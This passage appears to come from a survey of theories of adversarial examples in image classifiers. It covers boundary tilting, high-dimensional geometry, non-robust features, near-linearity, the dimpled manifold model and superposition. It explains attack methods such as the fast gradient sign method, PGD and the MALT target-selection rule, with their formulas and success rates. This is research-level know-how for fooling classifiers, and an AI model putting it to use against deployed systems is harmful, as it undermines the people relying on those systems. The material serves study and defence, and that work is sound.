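Tanay and Griffin's own explanation starts with the nearest-centroid classifier, which averages the training images of each class and gives a new image the label of the closer average. Its boundary lies halfway between the two averages, at right angles to the line joining them. They treat it as the linear classifier with the weakest adversarial examples, and measure how far any other linear classifier departs from it by the deviation angle $\delta$ between the two classifiers' weight vectors.

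If the averages are a distance $D$ apart and the boundary passes through their midpoint, the L2 distance from each average to the boundary is

$$\frac{D}{2}\cos\delta .$$

At 60 degrees this is half the value for the nearest-centroid classifier, and at 85 degrees it is about 9% of it. Tilting alone can therefore bring a boundary very close to the data.

Such a lean need not reduce accuracy. Suppose the first of two features is always 1 or −1, depending on the class, and the second is always 0, like a pixel in the corner of a digit image. The rules "is $x_1$ positive?" and "is $x_1 + 10x_2$ positive?" give the same answer on every input in the data. An attacker needs an L2 change of 1 to defeat the first rule but only about 0.1 to defeat the second, nearly all of it to the feature that never varies. Testing can't detect this difference because the second feature is always 0 in the test data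 too.

Almost the same thing happens if the data vary slightly in the direction of the tilt. Tanay and Griffin calculate the effect for normally distributed data. If the variance in one direction is a millionth of the variance in the other, tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes the label of only 0.2% of inputs.

Something must also cause the learning algorithm to tilt the boundary, and overfitting can do this. Tanay and Griffin replaced 5% of the images in their half-black, half-white task with pure noise, so that no classifier could have an error rate below 2.5% on new images. An SVM with regularisation, which discourages large weights, was mostly unaffected by the corrupted images and had a deviation angle of about 3 degrees. Without regularisation, the SVM fitted every training image, including the corrupted ones, by using tiny accidental differences between them. Its deviation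 angle was about 87 degrees, and barely visible perturbations that looked like noise could make it misclassify images.

On the 3s and 7s, they trained SVMs at seven levels of regularisation. The angle rose steadily from about 4 degrees at the strongest level to 83 at the weakest. Test error was lowest at an intermediate level. Some tilting therefore improved accuracy, but further tilting was into directions of low variance, and the model began to overfit.

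Regularisation only protects the model if it applies to the original pixels. When Tanay and Griffin rescaled every pixel to the same variance before training, the SVM's test error fell to 1.2%, but its angle rose to about 85 degrees. Rescaling magnifies the pixels that hardly change, so the model can give them a lot of influence with small weights. Many people standardise their features this way without thinking about attacks.

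Tanay and Griffin suggested that deep networks have the same problem because they overfit through a nonlinear version of tilting. Their explanation is partly that the boundary comes too close to the data in places where natural images don't occur. That can't be the whole explanation, because attacks restricted to plausible images also succeed, as *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) notes in its survey of the theories.

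### How a small error rate can put an error near every input

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, often cited as *Adversarial Spheres*, give an account that doesn't involve linearity at all. Their data consist of points on two spheres with the same centre, one with a radius of 1 and the other with a radius of 1.3. The classifier has to say which sphere a point is on. They proved that if any classifier is right on a share $p$ of the inner sphere, with $p$ at least one half, then the average L2 distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most of the order of

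$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{n}} .$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the number of standard deviations below which a share $p$ of a normal distribution lies, so it is 2.33 for 99%.

The proof relies on the fact that nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies close to the equator, whichever point is chosen as the north pole. This is because a random point's squared coordinates must add up to 1, so each of its $n$ coordinates is typically only about $1/\sqrt{n}$ in size. Suppose the classifier's errors form a cap around the pole that covers 1% of the sphere. The cap then has to reach down to a height of $2.33/\sqrt{n}$ above the equator, which is 0.10 in 500 dimensions. Most points are therefore about 0.1 from an error, even though two random points on the sphere are about 1.4 apart.

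Reducing the error rate helps very slowly. At one error in a million, the distance given by the formula is still only 0.21.

The networks that Gilmer and colleagues trained behaved much as the theorem predicts, with errors that depended on high dimension but not on linearity. One ReLU network, trained on 50 million points in 500 dimensions, made no errors on 20 million random test points, yet an attack that searched only along the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18. Below 100 dimensions, the same kind of attack found none. Gilmer and colleagues also built a network that squares its inputs and can represent the correct boundary exactly. It learned a perfect solution with unlimited training data. When trained on a million examples, it still made no errors on random points, but its boundary was wrong along most of the 500 axes and it had adversarial examples.

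Whether these results carry over to real data depends on the shape of the error region. The same amount of error is far from most inputs when it forms a single region, but near every input when it is scattered across many tiny ones. The shape doesn't affect the theorem about the sphere, because the theorem already covers the cap, which keeps errors as far away as possible. Shape matters a lot on MNIST, because digit images vary much more in some directions than in others.

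Gilmer and colleagues placed imaginary errors in the MNIST data and found that the error rate doesn't determine robustness. When they counted the 1% of images furthest out along a high-variance direction as errors, the average distance to an error was 6.59. For a real convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7%, it was 1.3. When the errors covered 0.01% of the data along a low-variance direction, it was 0.084. The vulnerability therefore comes from low-variance directions, as it does in boundary tilting.

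The sphere theorem also doesn't limit how robust an error-free classifier can be. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a nearly perfect and robust classifier for the two spheres that needs only a modest amount of data. The classifier links points that are closer together than a threshold slightly above $\sqrt{2}$. With high probability, this links all the points on the inner sphere to each other and leaves those on the outer sphere isolated.

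According to other, stronger theorems, even a perfect classifier must have adversarial examples in high dimensions, provided that no class is packed into a tiny part of the input space. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, leaves open whether real data have enough structure for these theorems not to apply.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested the assumption by fitting a box around all the images of a class and calculating its volume. For the seed images, the geometric mean of the box's side lengths shrank from 0.45 at 32×32 pixels to 0.05 at 96×96. With classes this concentrated, the lower limit that the theorem they examined places on the probability of an adversarial example falls below zero, so the theorem guarantees nothing. The boxes may be too small, since each seed class had only 300 original photographs and the rest were altered copies.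 But if the measurement is even roughly right, these theorems don't explain why the same study's networks became easier to fool at higher resolutions. The measurement also doesn't prove that robust classifiers exist for these images, because two concentrated classes can still lie close together.

### Non-robust features

Both boundary tilting and the sphere theorem treat adversarial examples as mistakes that accurate models happen to make near the data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that many come from patterns that really do predict the label. A feature, in their terms, is any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With labels $y$ of 1 or −1, the feature is useful if

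$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] > 0,$$

meaning that it agrees with the label on average. It is robustly useful if it still does so after an attacker has chosen the worst perturbation $\delta$ within the budget for each input:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0 .$$

A useful, non-robust feature helps predict the label on ordinary inputs, but small adversarial changes can make it misleading. One example is the faint difference in brightness between the vertical and horizontal lines used by Fawzi and colleagues. Standard training rewards only accuracy, so it doesn't penalize a model for using such features.

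Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training networks on labels that look wrong. They perturbed each CIFAR-10 image slightly so that a standard network classified it differently, then relabelled the image with that new class. A picture of a dog might be labelled "cat" while still looking like a dog. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on unaltered images with their correct labels. They repeated the experiment on a restricted version of ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs.

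| Training data | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, new class fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most persuasive because a network that relied on the visible objects in its training images would misclassify the test images. If every training image of a dog is labeled "cat", for example, it would call real dogs cats. To do well on the unaltered test images, the network has to learn from the perturbations, so they must contain patterns that also occur in natural images of the new class.

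In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training images to retain mainly what an adversarially trained network responds to. Standard training on those images produced a fairly robust network, so changing the data alone was enough to reduce the vulnerability.

This account changes the meaning of a tilted boundary. Ilyas and colleagues analyse two classes that follow normal distributions with the same spread, for which the most accurate classifier is linear. It divides the difference between the averages by the variance in each direction, so it gives large weights to directions in which the data vary little. For example, suppose one feature averages 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. A second averages 0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the two vary independently within each class, the results are:

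| Classifier | Weights | Accuracy | Distance from a class average to the boundary (L2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest centroid | 1 and 0.1 | 84% | 1.0 |
| Most accurate | 1 and 40 | 98.7% | 0.125 |

The most accurate boundary is about eight times closer to the data, even without overfitting. More data or better regularisation would not help, because the fragile feature is more reliable than the other on clean inputs. Training for accuracy would also favour the second feature in any other model that can use it, including a decision tree that splits on it.

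### Some adversarial examples are just bugs

*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) showed that useful features are not the only cause of adversarial examples. It constructed perturbations that fooled one CIFAR-10 network while ten others, trained separately on the same task, still classified the images correctly. With an L-infinity limit of 8/255, these perturbations succeeded against the target network 98.6% of the time but transferred to a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD perturbations.

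Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment. A network trained on his perturbed images predicted the true label only 2.5% of the time, compared with 23.7% for one trained on PGD images. His perturbations exploit quirks of a single network, so another model can't learn anything from them about real images.

Nakkiran's second example closely resembles Tanay and Griffin's corrupted-image example, but uses a deep network instead of an SVM. Each image is all black or all white apart from a little noise, with pixel values near −1 or 1, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear rule resists changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of them, including those with wrong labels. A change of 0.01 per pixel then made it misclassify almost every test image. A network trained for only one pass through the data was robust. Overfitting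 can therefore make a deep network fragile even if the data contain no fragile features.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, accepted these results and said they had never claimed that features were the only cause. They argued that fixing the bugs would leave the feature-based examples in place. They also noted that Nakkiran's perturbations don't transfer between models and that a new network learns nothing from them, which supports their view that adversarial examples transfer because different models learn the same fragile features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) keeps the distinction and calls examples that don't come from features "adversarial bugs".

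The definition of a non-robust feature also has a weakness. Goh showed that a mixture of a robust, useful feature and a fragile, useless one meets the definition, although it contains no fragile information about the class. Engstrom and colleagues agreed, but replied that such mixtures can't explain the 43.7%, because an attack would flip only the useless part, and the new network would then learn to associate the useful part with the wrong label.

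Later work has questioned how generally useful these features are. *Natural Jammers* (2026) cites a 2023 critique for the claim that they help only in supervised learning, where a model trains on labelled examples. It also identifies unaltered photographs on which robust models do better than standard ones, and argues that non-robust features mislead the standard models on these images even without an attacker.

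Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, write that there is still no consensus on the mechanism and propose superposition as another candidate. A network in superposition stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and a small change to one can disturb others. In toy models, Gorton and Lewis found that changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and that adversarial training changed the amount of superposition. In a ResNet-18 they tested only the effect of adversarial training, so the change in superposition there could be a consequence of robustness rather than its cause.

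## Are neural networks linear enough for the argument to apply?

A neural network is not a linear model, so the exact formulas for minimal perturbations don't apply to it exactly. They hold approximately if the network is close to linear over the distance an attacker needs to move the input. Goodfellow and colleagues conjectured that neural networks meet this condition, and supported the conjecture with experiments. Researchers have since proved it for some kinds of network, mostly ones with random weights.

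### Piecewise linear by design

A ReLU network acts as a single weighted sum of its inputs until a change to the inputs switches one of its units on or off. Each unit in a maxout network computes several weighted sums and outputs the largest, so the whole network is also linear as long as the same sum stays largest in every unit.

Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, write this out for a ReLU network with $t$ layers and no constant terms. For a given input $x$, take each layer's weight matrix and set to zero the columns that belong to inactive neurons. Call the result $W_i^x$. The network's output is then

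$$f(x) = W_t^x\, W_{t-1}^x \cdots W_1^x\, x ,$$

and the product of the matrices is the gradient. For example, suppose $f(x) = 2\,\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$. Around the input (3, 1) both units are active, and the network equals $x_1 + 3x_2$. Around (1, 3) the second unit is off, and the network equals $2x_1 + 2x_2$. The gradient jumps from (1, 3) to (2, 2) where $x_1 = x_2$, although the output itself has no jump there.

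The linear argument applies only if the gradient stays roughly the same across all the linear pieces between an input and its nearest adversarial example. Piecewise linearity doesn't guarantee this, because enough short straight pieces can follow any curve. In a large network with many units, even a small change to the input may switch some units on or off.

Goodfellow and colleagues expected neural networks to be linear enough because designers chose ReLU and maxout units for their almost linear behavior, which makes networks easier to train. Even sigmoid networks, whose units have an S-shaped response, usually need careful tuning to keep the units in the nearly straight middle part of the curve. If they are right, the near-linearity that makes networks easier to train also makes them easy to fool with small perturbations.

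### The fast gradient sign method

Write $J(x, y)$ for the model's loss on an input $x$ with the correct label $y$. If the network is nearly linear around $x$, a small perturbation $\eta$ changes the loss to approximately

$$J(x + \eta, y) \approx J(x, y) + \eta \cdot \nabla_x J(x, y) .$$

The attacker wants to make the last term as large as possible without changing any feature by more than $\epsilon$. This is the problem already solved for linear models, with the gradient in place of the weights. Each feature moves by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss:

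$$\eta = \epsilon\, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, y)\big) .$$

Under the linear approximation, $\eta$ raises the loss by $\epsilon \lVert \nabla_x J \rVert_1$. One pass of backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients in training, is enough to find $\eta$. For a network, unlike for logistic regression, $\eta$ is the worst perturbation only under the linear approximation. If the gradient changes direction between $x$ and $x + \eta$, a different perturbation within the same limit $\epsilon$ may raise the loss more.

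In 2014 the method worked well on undefended networks. With an epsilon of 0.25, a maxout network misclassified 89.4% of perturbed MNIST images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. With an epsilon of 0.1, a convolutional maxout network (which applies the same small filters across the whole image) misclassified 87.15% of perturbed CIFAR-10 images and gave the wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%. Preprocessing had given the CIFAR-10 pixel values a standard deviation of about 0.5, so that epsilon was a fifth of a standard deviation rather than a tenth of the usual 0-to-1 pixel range. A change no bigger than the smallest step of an 8-bit image altered GoogLeNet's label for a photograph.

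Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of such a crude method as evidence for their explanation. It is decent evidence, but a high error rate under a large perturbation doesn't show how close to linear the network's response was between the original input and the perturbed one. Softmax regression, which is linear, had an even higher error rate than the maxout network on MNIST.

In a more direct test, Goodfellow and colleagues moved one image of a 4 along the attack direction, varying epsilon from negative to positive values, and plotted the maxout network's score for each of the ten digits. The scores were visibly piecewise linear. The test covered only one image and one network, but measurements published a decade later on much newer networks look broadly similar.

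Linear behaviour should also produce confident answers far from the training data, because a weighted sum keeps growing as the input moves away. A maxout network given random noise instead of digits assigned some digit a probability above 0.5 in 98.35% of cases, and softmax regression did so in 59.8%.

### Transfer as evidence of a shared linear part

The same adversarial example can fool models with different designs or training data, which is hard to explain if adversarial examples come from the quirks of a highly nonlinear function. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks trained on the same task resemble the linear classifier for that task and so share its weaknesses.

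They built adversarial examples against a deep maxout network and gave the ones it misclassified to two shallow models, a softmax regression and an RBF network. The RBF network responds strongly only near learned centres and is much less linear.

| | Softmax regression | RBF network |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the same wrong digit as the maxout network | 54.6% | 16.0% |
| Gave the same wrong digit, counting only cases where it was also wrong | 84.6% | 54.3% |

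Dividing the first row by the second gives how often each model was fooled at all, about 65% for softmax regression and 29% for the RBF network. The linear model therefore shared more of the maxout network's errors, and when it did err, it gave the same wrong answer more often. But the RBF network's 54.3% agreement is still far above the 11% expected if it picked among the nine wrong digits at random. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that the RBF network has a strong linear component too. Another possible reason is that some digits look alike, so any reasonable classifier that misreads a 4 is likely to classify it as a 9.

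Ensembles also gave little protection. An ensemble of twelve maxout networks, each trained from a different random start, had an error rate of 91.1% on adversarial examples aimed at the whole ensemble and 87.9% on examples aimed at only one member.

If two models are both locally linear, it is possible to work out when transfer should succeed. Suppose an attacker moves an input a distance $r$ (in L2) against the gradient of the first model, and let $\theta$ be the angle between the two models' gradients at that input. The second model's answer changes once

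$$r \;\ge\; \frac{r_2(x)}{\cos\theta} ,$$

where $r_2(x)$ is the second model's own minimal perturbation. Transfer is therefore easier when the second model is fragile and the gradients point in similar directions. The alignment doesn't need to be close. With a cosine of 0.25, the attacker needs four times the second model's minimal perturbation. For two unrelated directions in 784 dimensions, a typical cosine is 1/28, and the attacker would need 28 times as much.

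The 2016 study *Transferability in Machine Learning* makes it harder to explain transfer by linearity alone, because the models it tested included decision trees, which have no useful gradient to align with another model's. A perturbation can still transfer to a tree if it moves features towards values typical of another class, because the features then cross the tree's thresholds. In that case, the models are responding to the same patterns in the data. Gorton and Lewis cite Demontis and colleagues (2019) for the similar view that adversarial examples transfer because models share representations.

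### Theorems about random networks

The first proofs concern untrained networks, whose weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution, much like those of a real network just before training.

Consider first a linear function $f(x) = w \cdot x$ in $d$ dimensions, with $w$ pointing in a random direction. The score equals $\lVert w \rVert \lVert x \rVert$ times the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, and that cosine is typically only about $1/\sqrt{d}$. Since the gradient is $w$, it follows that

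$$\lVert \nabla f(x) \rVert \, \lVert x \rVert \;\gg\; |f(x)| .$$

The distance to the boundary is $|f(x)| / \lVert \nabla f(x) \rVert$, so the inequality means the boundary is very close compared with the length of the input. With 10,000 features, the attacker needs a perturbation about 1% as long as the input.

A nonlinear function can satisfy the same inequality and still have no boundary nearby, if its gradient shrinks or turns along the way. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, rule this out with a bound on the error of the linear prediction. For a perturbation $u$,

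$$\big| f(x+u) - \big(f(x) + u \cdot \nabla f(x)\big) \big| \;\le\; \lVert u \rVert \, \max_{\lVert v \rVert \le \lVert u \rVert} \lVert \nabla f(x) - \nabla f(x+v) \rVert .$$

If the gradient changes by only a small fraction of its length within the distance $|f(x)| / \lVert \nabla f(x) \rVert$, the linear prediction is nearly right, and a step slightly longer than this distance flips the sign of the output. Proving that the gradient changes this little is the difficult part.

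Daniely and Schacham had avoided this requirement a year earlier. For random ReLU networks in which every layer is much narrower than the one before, they proved that the gradient's length stays above a fixed bound everywhere near a typical input. An attacker who follows the gradient in small steps will therefore reach the decision boundary after travelling about $\lVert x \rVert / \sqrt{d}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. The path may curve, so the theorem doesn't require the network to be nearly linear.

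In *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) proved that networks with one hidden layer and random weights are nearly linear. Their inputs have $d$ features and length $\sqrt{d}$, so a typical feature has a size of about 1. The output and the length of the gradient then stay roughly constant as $d$ grows. With a smooth activation function, the gradient changes by only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ for each unit of distance, so a step of constant length crosses the decision boundary before the gradient has changed much.

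For ReLU units, Bubeck and colleagues' proof needs somewhat more hidden neurons than inputs, but fewer than an exponential function of a small power of $d$. The proof also works with a direction that doesn't depend on the input, just as one pattern works for the whole dataset in a linear model. They describe their theorems as theoretical confirmation of the 2014 hypothesis.

Bartlett and colleagues extended the result to ReLU networks of any fixed depth. The perturbation again has a relative length of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, but the constant factor grows exponentially with the number of layers. The proof requires the narrowest layer to be wider than a power of the logarithm of the widest layer's width, with an exponent of 240 times the number of hidden layers. No practical network is close to that wide, so the theorem describes a limit. They also proved that the result requires a limit on depth.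 If depth grows as a suitable power of the input dimension, a random network computes an almost constant function, so an attacker can't flip its output.

Two newer papers cover convolutional networks, the traditional design for images: *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

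These results hold for any data, including tasks for which a robust classifier exists. In the theorem about spheres, by contrast, the shape of the data forces every imperfect classifier to have errors nearby. Daniely and Schacham consider tasks with a robust classifier more interesting, since people evidently manage them. But training makes the outputs larger on real inputs, which makes attacks harder, and Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks remain nearly linear.

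### What survives training?

In a small experiment, Daniely and Schacham trained networks with two to eight layers to tell even digits from odd ones, after scaling every image to a length of 28, the square root of 784, the number of pixels. Gradient descent found changes a few units long that made the networks misclassify most of 1,000 images. The theorem for random networks gives a distance of the order of 1, so training had not moved the decision boundary very far from the images.

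Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, explain how some of the randomness in a network's initial weights can remain after training. They assume that all the data lie in a linear subspace of the input space, as they would if some pixels were always black. Gradient descent changes a first-layer neuron's weights by adding multiples of training inputs. Those inputs have no component perpendicular to the subspace, so the weights in the perpendicular directions keep their random initial values. The trained network therefore responds to changes in those directions, which never occur in the data, and an attacker can use them.

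Suppose the input has $d$ dimensions, of which the data leave $\ell$ unused. The network has $m$ hidden neurons, and $k$ of those active on $x$ push against its current answer. With high probability, a perturbation at right angles to the data changes the answer and has an L2 length of at most

$$8\sqrt{2}\; |f(x)| \; \frac{m}{k} \, \sqrt{\frac{d}{\ell}} .$$

If a fixed share of the dimensions is unused and a fixed share of the neurons is active in this way, the length of the perturbation depends only on the size of the output. Training on the usual logistic loss nearly stops once the outputs are moderately large, so for the inputs closest to the margin the perturbation is tiny compared with the length of the input. The perturbation has the same direction for every input and differs only in length.

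The theorem makes restrictive assumptions: the network has one hidden layer, and only that layer's weights are trained. It also requires at least $32(m-1)\log(m^2 d)$ unused dimensions, far more than the number of neurons. For images of 784 pixels, this allows no more than three neurons. Melamed and colleagues describe this condition as a limitation of their proof technique and saw similar effects in deeper networks.

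Real images fit the subspace assumption only roughly. On MNIST, 86 of the 784 dimensions account for 90% of the variance, and on CIFAR-10, 98 of 3,072 do. The remaining 10% lies in the other dimensions, so the weights in those directions do not stay exactly at their initial values during training.

If leftover weights cause the fragility, shrinking them should reduce it. Melamed and colleagues proved that smaller initial weights and L2 regularisation, which shrinks all the weights a little at every step, both reduce the gradient at right angles to the data's subspace. In an experiment with three-layer networks on MNIST data reduced to 32 dimensions, smaller initial weights made unrestricted attacks harder but had little effect on attacks that stayed within that subspace. A network with smaller initial weights is just as piecewise linear, so some of the fragility comes from weights that serve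 no purpose, much like the boundary tilting that Tanay and Griffin found in linear models.

Other researchers attribute the vulnerability to gradient descent's implicit bias, its tendency to reach certain solutions when many would fit the training data. As Melamed and colleagues recount, Vardi and colleagues (2022) studied two-layer ReLU networks whose training examples are nearly at right angles. Training on the logistic loss favours solutions with a large margin, meaning high scores for the right answers relative to the size of the weights. In a linear model, a large margin of this kind also keeps the boundary far from the data in L2 distance, but in a network it may not. Vardi and colleagues proved that every solution that training might converge to is easy to fool. Their theorem requires a limited number of training examples and infinitely long training, and it covers only attacks on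 the training examples themselves.

### The scale at which networks look linear

Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, use Bubeck and colleagues' distinction between three scales of distance from an input. At very short distances, no ReLU unit switches on or off, so the network is exactly linear. At distances comparable to the length of the input vector, the network is highly nonlinear. Adversarial examples typically lie in between, at what they call the mesoscopic scale, where they expect networks to be almost linear.

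Their attack uses this to choose which wrong class to aim for. An attacker facing 1,000 classes can't afford a long search towards every one of them, so AutoAttack, the standard combination of four attacks, aims for the nine wrong classes with the highest scores. In a linear model that isn't the best choice. The distance to class $j$ from the current class $c$ is

$$\frac{f_c(x) - f_j(x)}{\lVert \nabla f_c(x) - \nabla f_j(x) \rVert} ,$$

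the gap between the scores divided by the rate at which the gap can close. A class that trails by 2 and gains 1 per unit of distance is 2 units away. One that trails by 3 and gains 3 is only 1 unit away, even though its score is lower. MALT ranks the 100 highest-scoring classes by this ratio and runs APGD, a multi-step attack, towards the best nine.

On nine networks that others had hardened against attack, MALT succeeded on every image that AutoAttack did. On eight of the nine, it also succeeded on a few more, at most 0.07% of the images. MALT ran about five times faster than AutoAttack on ImageNet and three and a half times faster on CIFAR-100. For two of the images on which only MALT succeeded, the target classes that worked ranked 18th and 52nd by score.

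The linear formula therefore predicts well which boundary is near. But MALT still takes 100 steps on each target, and much of its speedup comes from omitting AutoAttack's other searches. Its results would be much the same if networks were linear enough to rank the targets but not for a single step to reach them.

Melamed and colleagues also measured how much the gradient changes between an image and a point at the edge of the perturbation budget. It changed very little in random directions and noticeably more in adversarial ones, where small deviations add up. The average change was nearly the same on CIFAR-100 and on ImageNet, whose images have almost 50 times as many inputs. They count this as evidence of near-linearity, but their definition strictly requires the relative change to shrink towards zero as the dimension grows, which it did not do here.

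All of these measurements come from hardened networks, which may be smoother than ordinary ones. The theorem on trained networks covers only two-layer networks with a smooth activation function and data that lies in a subspace, and only directions perpendicular to that subspace.

### Why several steps beat one

Taking more steps clearly improves on the fast gradient sign method on real networks, but not on an exactly linear binary classifier. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* treats this as a weakness of the linear theory and suggests that local nonlinearity is critical. Melamed and colleagues, who defend near-linearity, also accept that this shows standard networks are not entirely linear at the scale that matters.

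The gap is widest in networks trained to withstand one-step attacks. Bubeck and colleagues recount that Goodfellow and colleagues made networks somewhat resistant with such training, and that Mądry and colleagues (2018) then showed that multi-step attacks still fool these networks. This training can produce gradient masking, in which case the network is still vulnerable but is not nearly linear along the first step.

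Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break a layer's activity down into separate features, to count the active features in the last stage of a ResNet-18. The average was 126 for clean images, 128 after a one-step attack, and 351 after PGD, a multi-step attack. PGD evidently disturbs the later layers in a way that one step does not, although a feature count doesn't measure curvature.

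A nearly linear network can even be robust. Melamed and colleagues cite several studies in which forcing a network to be more linear around its inputs made it harder to fool. This fits the formula for the distance to the boundary, $|f(x)| / \lVert \nabla f(x) \rVert$, since a linear function with a small gradient and a large score is robust. Near-linearity makes the nearest boundary easy to find, but the distance to it depends on the size of the gradient relative to the score.

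### The dimpled manifold model

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, by Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, gives an alternative account in which large gradients are central. It assumes that natural images lie on or near a manifold, a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space of all possible images. A network is evaluated only on this surface, so it can use the remaining dimensions in whatever way makes training easier.

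Shamir and colleagues propose that training has two phases. In the first, which is usually fast, the decision boundary moves close to the image manifold and stays there. In the second, the boundary develops shallow dimples, so that it passes just below the training images of one class and just above those of the other. A large gradient perpendicular to the manifold lets gentle bends separate the classes, but it also means that a tiny step off the manifold crosses the boundary. The perturbation looks like noise because it doesn't move the image towards real images of the other class.

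They watched both phases in small networks with two or three inputs, where the boundary can be drawn. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, they could only track the average distance from test images to the boundary. It fell quickly in the first few epochs (passes through the training data) and then fluctuated without falling further. This fits the model but isn't direct evidence of dimples.

In a stronger test, Shamir and colleagues approximated the image manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, and restricted PGD to directions either along the manifold or away from it. Attacks away from the manifold needed only slightly larger perturbations than unrestricted attacks, while attacks along it needed much larger ones. The changes along the manifold also made visual sense. For instance, to turn a plane into a bird, the attack recoloured the plane and shortened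 its wings.

The model also gives a geometric interpretation of the relabelling experiment by Ilyas and colleagues. In a simplified picture, the manifold is a horizontal sheet at height 0. The first network's boundary runs at −1 under the cats and at +1 over the dogs, and the network classifies everything above the boundary as a cat. An attack moves the cats down to −2 and the dogs up to +2, and the experimenter swaps their labels. If the second network puts its boundary one unit from each of its training images, on the correct side, that boundary also runs at −1 where the cats were and at +1 where the dogs were. The second network therefore classifies unaltered cats and dogs correctly. Shamir and colleagues consider this compatible with the idea of non-robust features, with the directions off the manifold serving as those features.

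None of this rules out near-linearity over short distances. A one-step attack needs a steep, steady gradient pointing off the manifold. The dimpled manifold model explains the steepness differently, by how training fits the boundary around the images. The 2023 theorem by Melamed and colleagues covers the special case of a flat manifold, where the steepness is left over from the random initial weights, whereas in the dimpled model training itself exploits the extra dimensions. Shamir and colleagues name transfer as the main problem they have not solved. They hope that the common shape of the image manifold will explain it, but the linear account at least offers a specific mechanism.

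### Superposition

Superposition, in which features overlap, is another possible explanation for the sensitive directions. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) tested it in an entirely linear network in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, which makes it possible to separate the two explanations.

Suppose a network's input holds evidence for $k$ classes, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence. The network compresses the input into $m$ numbers and computes a score for each class from them. If $m$ is smaller than $k$, the classes have to share dimensions. For example, four classes might share two dimensions, with classes 1 and 3 at opposite ends of one and classes 2 and 4 at opposite ends of the other. The score for class 1 is then its own evidence minus that for class 3, and the score for class 2 is its own evidence minus that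 for class 4. An input with evidence (0.6, 0.5, 0, 0) gets scores of 0.6 and 0.5 for the first two classes, so the network answers class 1. If an attacker raises the evidence for class 3 to 0.2, the score for class 1 drops to 0.4 and the network answers class 2, even though class 1 still has the most evidence.

For a network of this kind, the best L2 perturbation for raising class $b$ above class $a$ is proportional to

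$$W_e^{\top}(w_b - w_a) ,$$

where $W_e$ is the matrix that compresses the input and $w_a$ and $w_b$ are the weights that read out the two classes. The perturbations that PGD found matched this direction closely, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. That alone is weak support, because the formula holds for any linear network, with or without superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, similarly warns that an attack formula doesn't establish superposition as the source of the vulnerability.

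The better evidence comes from the network without compression, where $m$ equalled $k$. It learned to keep the classes separate, and 1,000 attempts at every perturbation limit tested produced no adversarial examples. Any change that altered the network's answer also altered the correct one. Both networks were linear, but only the one with overlapping classes was vulnerable. Stevinson and colleagues therefore present their work as refining the linear hypothesis, in which linearity lets gradient attacks work and the overlap between features determines which directions are sensitive.

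The same setup suggests a possible reason why attacks transfer between networks. When the evidence for different classes varied independently, networks trained from different random starts arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When strong correlations in the data linked all the classes in a ring, the networks learned nearly identical arrangements, and 98% transferred. Two linear networks can therefore have quite different weaknesses, unless the data lead them to similar solutions.

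The evidence from image classifiers is less direct. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with a narrow layer before the output and checked whether the overlap between classes predicted how an attack would affect the scores of classes other than the original and the target. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the ten classes shared two dimensions, but only 0.16 when there were ten dimensions. The network with two dimensions was also a poor classifier, with 58.7% accuracy compared with 89.3%. The high correlation shows that attacks follow the pattern of overlap, but not that overlap makes the network easier to fool.

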